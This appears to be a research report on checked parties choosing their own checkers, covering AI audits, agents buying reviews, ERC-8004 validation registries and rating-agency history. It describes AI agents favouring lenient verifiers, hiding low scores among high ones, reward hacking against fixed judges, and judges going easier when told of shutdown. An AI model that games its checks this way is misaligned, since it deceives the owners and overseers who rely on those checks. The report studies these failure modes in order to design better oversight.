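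New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of a compulsory AI audit, and many employers seem to have ignored the law. Since July 2023, an employer that uses automated software to screen candidates must have had the software audited for bias by an independent auditor within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. For example, if it selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

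The law bars auditors who helped develop or use the software or who have a financial interest in the employer or seller. But the law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether it does. An employer that says its recruiters make the final decision can conclude that it needs no audit.

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Grossman's buyers could interpret a seller's silence only if they knew what information the seller had, and outsiders don't know that about these employers.

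The city did little to find out. It relied mainly on complaints and received two in the first two years. In a 2025 audit of the law's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one not complying. The Comptroller's staff, in effect back-checking the city's work, looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. This suggests that the city had missed most of the problems.

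The FRONTIER Act would make this kind of omission harder. Its requirements depend mainly on computing power, revenue and spending, which are harder to redefine than the role of a company's recruiters. Large developers would also have to register with the government, which would publish a list of them. Local Law 144 has no such list, so nobody knows how many audits there should be.

### Current voluntary testing

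Until the Illinois audits begin, no US law requires a developer to let outsiders test its most advanced models. Many developers do it anyway, on terms they negotiate with each evaluator.

Evaluators differ on whether to accept money from developers. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has worked for developers under commercial contracts. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, does not accept payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release.

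An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. The developer decides who gets access, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, so it could exclude an evaluator that embarrassed it from the next round of testing. The developer may also control publication. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. OpenAI says such reviews protect confidential information and correct errors, but readers would have to take the company's word that it asked for no other changes.

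*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes rules for this market. It describes four levels of assurance. The levels rise with the auditor's access and the depth of its investigation, so readers can tell a brief test from a thorough one. A developer could no longer call both "an independent evaluation", as the payments agent could when it bought the ten-cent review.

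To protect independence, they want auditors to disclose financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between the industry and auditing. They also want standard contract terms on scope, access and publication, so that a developer can't use each negotiation to narrow the audit or control what the auditor reports. A developer could still choose its auditor under these rules. Another suggestion is to explore ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

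### Whether licences, access and penalties are enough

Weil objects that a developer allowed to hire its own auditor will hire a lenient one. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that it lacks both truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events they describe.

Defenders can reply that it matters little who picks the auditor if every candidate has a licence, can see everything it needs and reports directly to the government. A developer that withholds records risks a fine of up to $1 million a day, and an independent verification organization (IVO) that approves an unsafe model risks its whole business. Fathom welcomes the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

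But competition among IVOs would weaken the threat of losing a licence. Few companies are large enough to need an IVO. Suppose there are six, split equally among three IVOs, so that each IVO has two clients and gets half its income from each. By the reputation condition, an IVO will risk approving an unsafe model to keep a client unless the chance of losing its licence is above 50 percent. With two IVOs, the chance need only be above a third, and with one, the company has no other IVO to switch to.

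The chance of losing a licence also depends on whether officials can recognise a bad assessment. They would have to show that a model's risk of catastrophe outweighed its benefits, or that the IVO had failed to follow its plan or had breached its duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns, in its critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, that evaluations of severe risks and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds that it is very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend them to.

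Gujarat's old system also had compulsory audits, reports to the regulator and a penalty for dishonest auditors, yet false reports were common. AI developers can afford proper assessments, which many of Gujarat's plants did not pay for, and officials with only a handful of IVO reports could study each one closely. These differences may help, but Gujarat's regulator could check a report by having the smoke measured again, and officials may have no equivalent way to check an IVO's report.

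The FRONTIER Act does allow something similar. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The official could tell the developer to obtain the assessment or order a licensed IVO to carry it out, and the bill doesn't require that IVO to be the one the developer hired. If the official used this power on a random sample of reports, each IVO would know that a competitor its client had not chosen might repeat its work. But the official wouldn't have to use the power, and the bill doesn't say who would pay.

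## What AI agents do when they buy or choose their own checks

A coding agent can buy a review in seconds, in the middle of a job, whereas an AI company hires its auditor once a year after negotiating a contract. The person the agent works for may never learn that the agent had a choice. Researchers have only begun to study such purchases. They have measured how carefully agents spend money, what agents miss when they test their own work, and how lenient AI checkers are.

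### How the choice reaches the agent

An AI agent can pay for a check through x402, a payment protocol that lets it pay for one web request at a time. The agent sends a request to a service, receives a price, and pays in digital currency as part of the same exchange. Sellers can charge as little as a tenth of a cent. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026. That total covers purchases of every kind, and checks are probably a small part of it.

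The agent also needs some way to decide whether a check is worth its price. Many AI systems split a job into steps, and a mistake at one step can spoil the later ones, but checking every step is expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, found that adding a check could make a task cost up to 53 times as much, and that dearer checks were not always better. Their system picks from several kinds of check, such as asking a model to criticise its own answer or having two models debate. It gives each one a score:

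*score* = *accuracy gained* − *λ* × *cost*

The user sets *λ*, which reflects how reluctant she is to spend. A check's score is the accuracy it adds, in points, minus *λ* times its price in cents. Suppose a cheap check adds 10 points for 2 cents and an expensive one adds 14 points for 8 cents. If *λ* is 1, the cheap check scores 8 and the expensive one 6. If *λ* is 0.5, the cheap check scores 9 and the expensive one 10.

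Ro and colleagues trained a small model to predict which check would score best on a given task. Their system checks the final step first, then the opening step, then the steps that combine the most earlier results, until the budget runs out. Accuracy was 18.3 percent higher on average than with no checking, and the checks cost 26 percent less than those chosen by a rival method.

The same formula describes omission. In the earlier example, a fault cost the principal $1,000 and the agent $10, so an agent that could keep unspent money would behave as if *λ* were 100 times the value the user would choose. Sherlock avoids this because the user sets *λ*, and because the small model was trained on tasks with known answers and so gains nothing from an easy check.

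*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the decision away from the agent doing the work. A coding agent proposes its next action and a much smaller model scores it. If the score is low, the agent must propose alternatives, and the small model picks one. On 500 real software problems, the small model intervened on 3.43 percent of the agent's actions. The share of problems solved rose from 75.47 to 77.20 percent, at 1.09 times the cost.

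That gain is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the cost figure leaves out the expense of running the small model. The saving over constant checking is much clearer. When the coding agent itself compared alternatives at every step, it spent 3.35 times as much as with no checking and solved 75.27 percent of the problems. Developers therefore have a good commercial reason to make checks optional, and the simplest way is to let the agent decide when it needs one.

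### When one agent vouches for another

An agent can also hire other agents. The shop owner's agent might hire a second agent to write the code for retried payments, and the second might hire a third to test it. The owner has no dealings with the tester and may not know it exists.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, suggests that each agent in such a chain check the one it hired and pass a signed report upwards. The owner's agent would examine the second agent's work and the signed evidence that the second agent had checked the third. Liability would follow the same path, so the owner could hold her agent responsible for everything, and her agent could claim against the one it hired.

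A signature proves who wrote a report, but the report can still be wrong. The second agent chose the tester, and if the tests fail, it must repair the code or pay someone else to, so it has a reason to accept doubtful tests. Errors also become more likely as the chain gets longer. If each of four agents reports correctly 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four reports will be correct only 81 percent of the time.

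Tomašev and colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify how each agent does its checking. That helps only if the agent can't choose its own certifier. They also expect agents that compete on price and speed to avoid expensive safety checks, and they would make some checks compulsory for work such as financial transactions.

### The ERC-8004 registries

Agents that have never dealt with each other need a way to tell which ones are reliable. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared records that no single party can alter unnoticed. One registry gives each agent an identity, another collects ratings from clients, and a third, the validation registry, records independent checks of an agent's work.

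In a version of the specification published by Ethereum, validation has four steps:

1. The agent's owner, or an operator acting for the owner, files a request. The request names the validator and links to a file containing what the validator needs, including the agent's inputs and outputs.
2. The named validator, and nobody else, can answer. It gives a score from 0 to 100 and may attach evidence.
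3. The validator can answer the same request again, for example to update its score.
4. Anyone can look up the request and the score. The registry can also report an agent's average score, from all validators or only from selected ones.

The agent's side therefore decides whether a check happens, who performs it and what the validator sees. The standard leaves the validator's pay and any penalty for a wrong answer to the validator's scheme. The agent's side clearly lacks only one of the five powers over a check, which is control over who sees the result.

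Losing that power makes it harder to shop for an approval. An agent that collects three rejections before an approval leaves all four requests on a public list that it can't edit. But it could show its work privately to several validators and file a request only with one that would approve it, as bond issuers could when nobody knew which ratings they had sought. It could also hide a bad score among good ones, since one important job that scores 20 and nine trivial jobs that score 100 give an average of 92.

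In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the ERC-8004 standard on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to May 13. They found no live validation registry on any of them, so nobody could have observed agents buying or choosing their own checks under the standard in those months. The team could study the ratings registry, where most of the ratings looked worthless.

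| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

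Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This could flag some honest reviewers, for example if one platform funded the accounts of all its users. The other evidence doesn't depend on that method. Zhang and colleagues report from the same study that more than 98 percent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and that one top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above 90 out of 100.

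The published specification for the ratings registry requires a client to get the agent's signed permission before rating it, which would let agents pick their reviewers. In the version that Xiong and colleagues describe, anyone except the agent's owner and operators can leave a rating, but an owner can get around this by opening new accounts and rating the agent from those.

### How reward can favour a lenient checker

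An agent could come to prefer lenient checkers without anyone intending it. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many actions and the training makes the better-rewarded ones more common. Suppose an approval is worth 10 to the agent. A strict checker charges 2 and approves 60 percent of its work, and a lenient one charges 1 and approves 90 percent. On average, the agent earns:

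- with the strict checker, 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4
- with the lenient checker, 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

An agent that tries both checkers will earn twice as much with the lenient one, so training will push it toward that checker. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that the checker is lenient or that any of its own work is faulty. Price isn't the main cause, because if both checkers charged 2, the agent would still earn 7 with the lenient one and 4 with the other.

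Suppose the strict checker approves exactly the sound work, and the lenient one approves all of that plus some faulty work. Then 30 of every 100 jobs are faulty ones that only the lenient checker approves. The agent does better with the strict checker only if the penalties for those faults average more than 4 per job across all 100 jobs. The penalty for a fault, multiplied by the chance that someone discovers it, must therefore exceed 13.3. If owners discover half the faults, the penalty must exceed 26.7, which is more than two and a half times the value of an approval.

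Letting the agent repair rejected work narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If a repair costs 3 and always succeeds, and the agent pays the checker's fee again, the agent earns 6 with the strict checker and 8.6 with the lenient one.

This argument applies only if the agent chooses its checkers during training and its reward depends on their approval. A developer can avoid the second condition by scoring the agent with hidden tests. But an operator can produce the same result without training. An operator that tries ten versions of an agent and keeps the one that gets the most approvals per dollar will tend to keep one that uses the lenient checker.

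There is some evidence that models can learn to get better ratings without doing better work. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites earlier research in which training a model against a fixed automatic scorer eventually lowered its real quality while its score kept rising. It also cites research in which training on human approval made people more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. Those models were given their checkers. An agent that chooses its own can raise its score more easily, by picking a lenient one.

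### How agents spend a client's money

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested how carefully 12 AI models spend money. Each agent did 80 tasks buying data within a budget from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The payments were real x402 transfers of tiny sums. The agent chose its sellers and decided which checks to make. It could compare a quote with the listed price, look through its receipts before paying again, or compare a delivery with the order.

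Agents often skipped these checks or ignored the results, even though the checks required no purchase. They paid again for data they already had in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to, and accepted a price above the listed one in 60 of 343 cases. Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one trap, and 119 of the 960 runs contained a payment or budget error.

The models' results differed widely. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers, and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it faced, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

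Agents were better at keeping to a limit than at noticing a bad deal. They succeeded in 94 percent of runs on tasks built around a tight budget and 66 percent of runs on tasks built around dishonest sellers. Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task. The comparison is rough because the two groups of tasks may not be equally hard, but it suggests that a client should state a rule wherever possible and rely less on the agent to notice problems.

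An agent could fail a task and still spend less of the client's money than one that passed. In one task, a seller asked for another tenth of a cent for a company filing that the agent had already bought. Sonnet 5.5 paid and failed, having spent 1.3 cents in all. Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from another seller for a cent, and passed, having spent 2.2 cents.

Each model attempted each task only once, and the authors work for BlockRun, which runs the service through which the agents reached their models. The agents were also checking sellers rather than their own work, which matters more for the question of choice. No agent had anything to gain by skipping the checks, so the errors look like carelessness. An agent checking its own work would be just as careless and might also have a motive to skip checks.

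### A builder's tests against a fresh verifier

Sion and April measured what an agent misses when it checks itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans, and wrote tests for them. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first one's conversation, also wrote tests, first from the specification alone and then after reading the code. Sion and April ran both copies' tests on versions of the services containing 46 planted faults in total, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

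The fresh copy's tests did better on 11 faults and the builder's on one. They tied on the other 34, mostly because both caught them every time. The difference came from behaviour that the builder had coded correctly but hadn't thought to test. One planted fault was the mistake from the payments example, recognising a repeated payment by the login session. The builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten trials, while the fresh copy's tests caught them in six.

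GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, did about as well as the builder's own tests. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the result may only mean that GPT-5.5 is a weaker tester than Sonnet 5.5. But a principal can't assume that a model from a different company will be the better check.

Strict tests also produced false alarms. Every program the builder finally delivered was correct, yet the fresh copy's tests would have blocked more than half of them.

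| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85% | 0 of 15 |
| A fresh copy of the same model | 96% | 8 of 15 |
| Another company's model | 87% | 0 of 15 |

These figures correct for an error in the test software, which had counted many valid tests as failures. Most of the invalid tests required something the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of unusual characters.

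In this experiment, an agent rewarded for approvals would have learned to avoid the best verifier, because only that verifier ever rejected its work. The builder could fairly have objected to being rejected, since the work was sound. So a principal who wants agents to submit to strict checks also needs a way to correct wrong rejections. Sion and April let the builder dispute rejections, and in one case it correctly explained that the tests were failing because the test software had run them incorrectly.

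### Leniency and self-preference in AI judges

Many of the checkers an agent could hire are language models, called judges, that read a piece of work and give a verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges go easier on a model when they know how their verdict will affect it. Three judges marked 1,520 written answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every answer once with neutral instructions and once with each of three added sentences. One said that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, another said that they would lead to its permanent shutdown, and the third said that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users.

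The added sentence mostly made the judges more lenient. The largest change came on borderline answers from a collection of harmful requests. A version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1 percent of them unsafe under neutral instructions but only 23.3 percent when told that high scores would lead to wide release, although a careful judge would have become stricter. All three judges became more lenient on these answers under all three sentences, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points.

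The changes were usually smaller on plainly harmful answers, and some went in the opposite direction. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of their 72 comparisons as lenient, but those 58 include comparisons in which nothing changed, so the overall tendency toward leniency is weaker than the count suggests.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. A keyword search of 4,560 of these explanations found none that mentioned the consequences for the model. A principal who read them would have had no warning of any influence those consequences had on the verdict. Similarly, the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell how much their role had influenced them.

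An agent that writes its reviewer's instructions could add such a sentence itself, perhaps just by explaining why the job matters. The result is weaker evidence about catering, because the judges had no fee or future business at stake.

Judges also tend to favour work by related models. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human readers on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the 12 combinations where a judge assessed answers from its own model or a related one, it favoured those answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. Being related doesn't fully explain the bias, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but was 7 points harder on GPT-4's, and Llama 3.3 was slightly hard on its own.

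The bias was strongest on overall quality and naturalness, at more than 5 points, and weakest on safety, at 1.7. It should therefore matter less for code that can be checked by running tests, and Sion and April's best tester was a copy of the builder. A copy may be a good choice for finding faults but a poor one for judging whether a report is well written.

A judge that stays the same can still become more lenient as the agents it checks improve. Li took code fixes from 35 public versions of coding agents, working on 250 real software problems, and compared three judges' verdicts with the results of running each project's own tests. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted fixes that had failed the tests. The same pattern appeared with eight versions of another coding system on the same problems. Perhaps a better agent's failures look more convincing. A principal who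 measured a judge's error rate on last year's agents would therefore underestimate how much bad work it passes now.

Li also tested one likely explanation, that a judge believes the agent's own account of what it did. Judges saw the agent's closing report in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The report had no detectable effect on how often they accepted failed fixes.

None of these experiments let an agent choose between checkers whose strictness it knew. Chen and colleagues' agents chose sellers, Sion and April assigned the verifiers, and the judges in the other studies had no clients who could leave. The experiments therefore don't show whether today's agents would choose a lenient checker if they could.

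A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give an agent some code it knows is faulty and some it knows is sound, offer it a strict reviewer and a lenient one at the same price, and count how often it chooses each. They could tell some agents that the owner pays for approved code and others that she pays only for code that works. If the first group chose the lenient reviewer more often, the incentive would be the likely reason.

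### How agents differ from firms

Bond issuers and audited companies are the best-studied examples of parties that choose their own checkers, but AI agents differ from them in ways that could make the problem larger or easier to fix.

Agents that run on the same model can act like one very large client. Sonnet 5.5 paid again in nine cases out of nine, which suggests how uniformly the copies can behave. But if the copies came to prefer a lenient reviewer, the developer could correct that preference in all of them at once, which no regulator can do with companies.

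Checkers built on AI models also make many of the same mistakes, even when the models come from different companies. The five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study disagreed with the human verdict 38 percent of the time on average, but when one was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair 69 percent of the time. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9 percent of pairs, whereas independent errors would make all five wrong together on about 0.8 percent. An agent would therefore gain less from shopping among such judges than the earlier example with independent errors suggests. Extra opinions would also help an owner less, and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge.

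Reputation is weaker among agents because new identities are easy to get. A disgraced reviewing service for agents may need only a new registration to reopen under another name, which an audit firm can't easily do. The service may therefore risk almost no future income (*L* in the condition for honesty) by giving a false verdict.

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting how much money fake identities can take rather than trying to detect them. In their system, each agent sets how much money it will trust particular other agents with. A payment goes through only if a chain of these trust limits connects the two parties and every link has enough left to cover it. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to a dishonest group, the group can never put more than $20 of their money at risk, however many identities it creates. The limit held in tests with 10,000 fake identities. But admitting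 an ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is too much for a ten-cent review.

The last difference favours the principal. An agent's operator can write the rules for checking into its code, which shareholders can't do with a manager. The code can require the work to pass a check or reserve money for one. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a company's proposal for settling deals between agents, starts from the point that a valid payment doesn't prove that anyone did the work properly. Before the work begins, the parties sign a contract whose terms determine which verifiers will run. An agent could still press for a lenient verifier during the negotiation, but it couldn't switch to one after seeing how the work turned out.

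The operator may have its own reason to prefer an easy check. If shop owners pay it for every job they accept, it gains from approvals just as its agents would. If it hard-coded the ten-cent reviewer, all its customers would get a check that misses double charges, even though its agents hadn't chosen that reviewer.

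## How to keep the choice away from the checked party, and what that costs

An operator can stop its agents from skipping a check by writing the check into its code. The agents may still be able to choose the checker, decide what it sees, or withhold a bad result, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

| Design | What it takes from the checked party | What the checked party can still do |
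|---|---|---|
| Gate | Skipping the check | Pick the checker, or pass the work off as a kind that needs no check |
| Reserved check budget | Saving money by checking less | Spend the budget on lenient checkers |
| Assignment by lot or rota | Picking the checker | Control what the checker sees |
| Appointment by a regulator | Picking the checker and setting its task | Lobby the regulator, or move to another one |
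| Pooled fund | Raising, cutting or withholding the fee | Refuse access, or stop contributing |
| Register of checks | Hiding a bad verdict | Sound out checkers before registering |

### Gates and reserved budgets

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a gate for agents that operate office software. Suppose a user asks an agent to postpone a briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team must change, but a flight booking must not. When the agent reports that it has finished, the task stays open until a separate verifier, which shares none of the agent's reasoning, confirms from fresh screenshots that the right things changed and the booking didn't. In tests on 36 tasks, the system met such requirements more often than ordinary agents did, but it used more computing.

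A gate tests only the conditions that someone wrote down, and an agent may be able to avoid it entirely. If the gate applies to payments code and the agent describes its job as "checkout page design", nobody will simulate a dropped connection. The platform should therefore ignore the agent's description and classify the job from the owner's request and the files that changed.

A reserved budget is simpler. The shop owner could set aside $3 of her agent's $20 for checks and take back whatever the agent doesn't spend. The agent then gains nothing by skipping a review, but it could still buy thirty ten-cent reviews and show her only the most favorable one, so someone else also has to pick the reviewer.

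### Drawing the checker by lot or rota

A rota shares the work evenly, but an agent that knows whose turn is next can wait for a reviewer it prefers. A lottery avoids this if the agent gets only one draw per job. If the agent can cancel and resubmit, and a third of the reviewers are lenient, it has a 70 percent chance of drawing a lenient one within three tries.

The main drawback of a lottery is poorer matching. If only two of ten reviewers understand payments, a plain lottery picks one of them a fifth of the time. The platform could limit the draw to those two, but the agent would then know it faced one of them, and could more easily learn their weaknesses or bribe them. Only a larger supply of specialists would improve matching without making the draw more predictable.

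The platform also has to send the reviewer the whole project and the owner's original instructions. Otherwise the agent could still send only its safest file, even if it can't choose the reviewer.

### The Franken amendment

The United States came close to assigning rating agencies after the 2008 crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken, as PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported. It covered structured products such as CDOs, where the agencies' worst failures had occurred. According to the text, which the SEC later reprinted, the system would have worked like this:

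1. A new Credit Rating Agency Board, with investors in the majority, decides which agencies are qualified to rate each kind of product.
2. An issuer that wants a first rating must ask the Board and may not approach an agency itself.
3. The Board picks an agency by lottery, rota or some other method that ignores the issuer's preference. It can give more work to agencies with better records.
4. The agency may refuse if it explains why in writing, and the Board then picks another.
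5. The issuer pays the agency a reasonable fee.
6. The issuer may buy more ratings from any agency it likes.

The amendment did not become law. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, recounts that Representative Barney Frank thought it left too many questions about its consequences unanswered, and that negotiators replaced it with a study. That compromise became section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act.

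Section 939F gave the SEC two years to report to Congress. The SEC then had to make a rule that stopped issuers from choosing the agency for a first rating, using the Senate's system unless it found a better one. The U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* left the SEC much discretion over this rule. It set no deadline for the rule and required the SEC to act only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate".

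The report came out in December 2012, almost five months late. It compared assignment with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. More than 25 experts attended the roundtable in May 2013, and Carrier Management (2013) noted that the SEC had still not taken a side. No assignment board followed, and in 2021 Representative Brad Sherman was sponsoring a bill to create one, according to Strategic Finance's *Approach to Bond Rating Under Scrutiny*. The *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, a draft from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats, would have extended assignment to corporate issuers. The instruction to the SEC was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026.

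### The arguments over assigned ratings

Hall (2013), in *Opening Statement of Stephen Hall*, argued for the amendment on behalf of Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for financial reform. He said the other reforms in Dodd-Frank only disclosed or contained the agencies' conflict of interest, while assignment would change their incentives. He also said that the industry would pay for assignment, and that the cost would be tiny compared with that of another crisis. Better Markets put the cost of the last one at $13 trillion or more.

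SIFMA (2011), the trade association for securities firms, banks and asset managers, made the fullest case against the plan. Some of its members issue structured products and would have lost their choice of rating agency, but SIFMA said its investor members also opposed the plan.

One objection was that the Board could not handle the number of deals. SIFMA counted 1,674 a year between 2004 and 2009, or six or seven every working day. A computer can easily draw that many names, and Italy already uses one to draw names for its towns. Judging which agencies deserve more work is much harder, because the Board would need staff who understood every agency's methods, and such people are scarce.

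Qualified agencies were scarce too. When the SEC asked for comments in *Solicitation of Comment To Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), eight agencies were registered to rate asset-backed securities, and the three largest had produced about 94 percent of the outstanding ratings of structured products. An equal lottery among the eight would have sent more than 60 percent of new deals to the five agencies that had produced only about 6 percent of the ratings. Weighting the lottery by capacity would have avoided that, but it would have sent nearly every deal to the same three agencies that had failed before 2008.

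SIFMA also expected delays, because an issuer and an agency negotiate over information, cost and liability before work starts, and the amendment let only the agency withdraw. A standard contract would probably have solved most of this. A harder problem was that many investment funds have rules about which agencies' ratings they accept. An issuer assigned an unfamiliar agency might have to buy a second rating.

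The cost of a second rating looks bearable. Dyess reports that rating agencies earned about three times as much on mortgage securities as on ordinary bonds. At three times S&P's top 2008 rate for corporate bonds, a second rating would add a one-time fee of about 0.13 percent of the issue.

The strongest objection to assignment is that agencies have less reason to do better work if it can't win them clients. The Cato Institute's 2022 testimony, *A Notch Above*, made this argument against Sherman's bill. The year before, Jim Nadler of Kroll told a House hearing that assignment might discourage thorough research, according to SIFMA's *HFSC NRSRO Hearing*.

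According to Hamilton (2010), Franken proposed giving more jobs to the most accurate agencies and fewer to sloppy ones. This works only if the Board can measure accuracy. An AAA rating means a security should survive even something like the Great Depression, so a careless agency can look accurate for decades. SIFMA feared that agencies would copy one another's methods to satisfy the Board. Rewarding a reviewer of payments code for accuracy is much easier, because double charges show up within weeks.

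The SEC's report raised a different concern, that the plan would change too little because issuers could still shop for extra ratings. But investors could have compared those ratings with the assigned one, which an issuer couldn't have left out just because it was low.

SIFMA preferred an existing rule, 17g-5, under which an issuer must offer every agency the information it gives the one it hires. Other agencies can then publish unsolicited ratings, but nobody pays them to, and analysing a CDO is expensive. At the roundtable, Martin Hughes of the mortgage company Redwood Trust suggested that no agency should rate two deals in a row for the same issuer. Dyess objects that the agency would still try to please the issuer to win the deal after next. He concludes that the Board, despite its faults, was the best option available.

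### Who captures the assigner

Checkers may try to please a body that assigns their work, just as they might a paying client. The SEC asked whether politicians would pressure the Board assigning ratings work, and whether rating agencies would bias their ratings to get more assignments from it. SIFMA pointed out that an agency had just downgraded the United States. A Board that disliked the decision could have sent that agency less work.

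The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) shows how checked parties can gain influence over the authority that appoints their checkers. The OTS supervised thrifts, which mostly make home loans, and appointed their examiners. It received no money from Congress and relied on fees from the industry, according to its *Annual Report*. A thrift could convert to another kind of bank and take its fees to a different regulator. A bank could also become a thrift and come under the OTS, as the bank owned by Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did in 2007.

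The largest failure of a bank supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was that of Washington Mutual, which had more than $188 billion in insured deposits when it collapsed in 2008. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that the OTS identified over 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008. They included weak lending standards and poor appraisals, and they appeared in one examination report after another. Yet the OTS didn't regulate the bank adequately and resisted the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's attempts to do so, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of the findings, *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*.

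The checks on Washington Mutual worked fairly well. The failure came when the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which depended on the bank for fees, had to act on them. The fees may not explain all of the failure, since many people who earned nothing from the bank also underestimated mortgage risk. Dodd-Frank abolished the OTS and gave its work to other regulators, mainly the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which also relies on fees. This left banks with one fewer regulator to move to.

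An assigner is safer if it is funded by a levy that the checked parties can't escape by going elsewhere. The Franken Board would have charged the rating agencies, which could have avoided the levy only by giving up assigned work. The board would then have depended for its money on the agencies it was supposed to judge, though not on the issuers.

### Checkers appointed by a regulator and paid by the firm

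Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order an outside expert, called a skilled person, to review a financial firm it is worried about. The FCA decides whether the review happens and what it covers, and the firm pays. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint the expert. The FCA can hire one itself after comparing candidates' skills, resources and conflicts of interest, or the firm can nominate one and, if the FCA approves, sign the contract.

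In practice, the firm under review usually picks the expert. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* counts 31 reviews. The firm appointed the expert in 26 of them and the FCA in five. In the next three months the FCA ordered eight more reviews and appointed none of the experts. To appoint an expert itself, the FCA must follow public procurement rules and sometimes run a tender, so convenience may explain the pattern. The firm may also know better what expertise it needs.

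The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £2.5 million each on average, so experts have good reason to appeal to the firms that nominate them. But they also need the FCA's approval every time. Only 11 expert firms carried out the 31 reviews, and an expert firm that lost the FCA's trust would lose this work from every client at once. This is a stronger restraint than an auditor faces when it displeases investors, though it depends on the FCA noticing when a review is too lenient.

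### Paying from a pool

A pooled fund keeps a checker's income from depending on any one client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, a large company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those that had worked with the same developer for a set period.

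The developer would no longer control the choice of checker or the fee. It would still control access to its models, and it could leave because the proposal is voluntary. If five developers each paid $30 million, one that disliked its assessments could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund, so the checked parties would help shape its first rules. A compulsory levy would avoid most of these problems.

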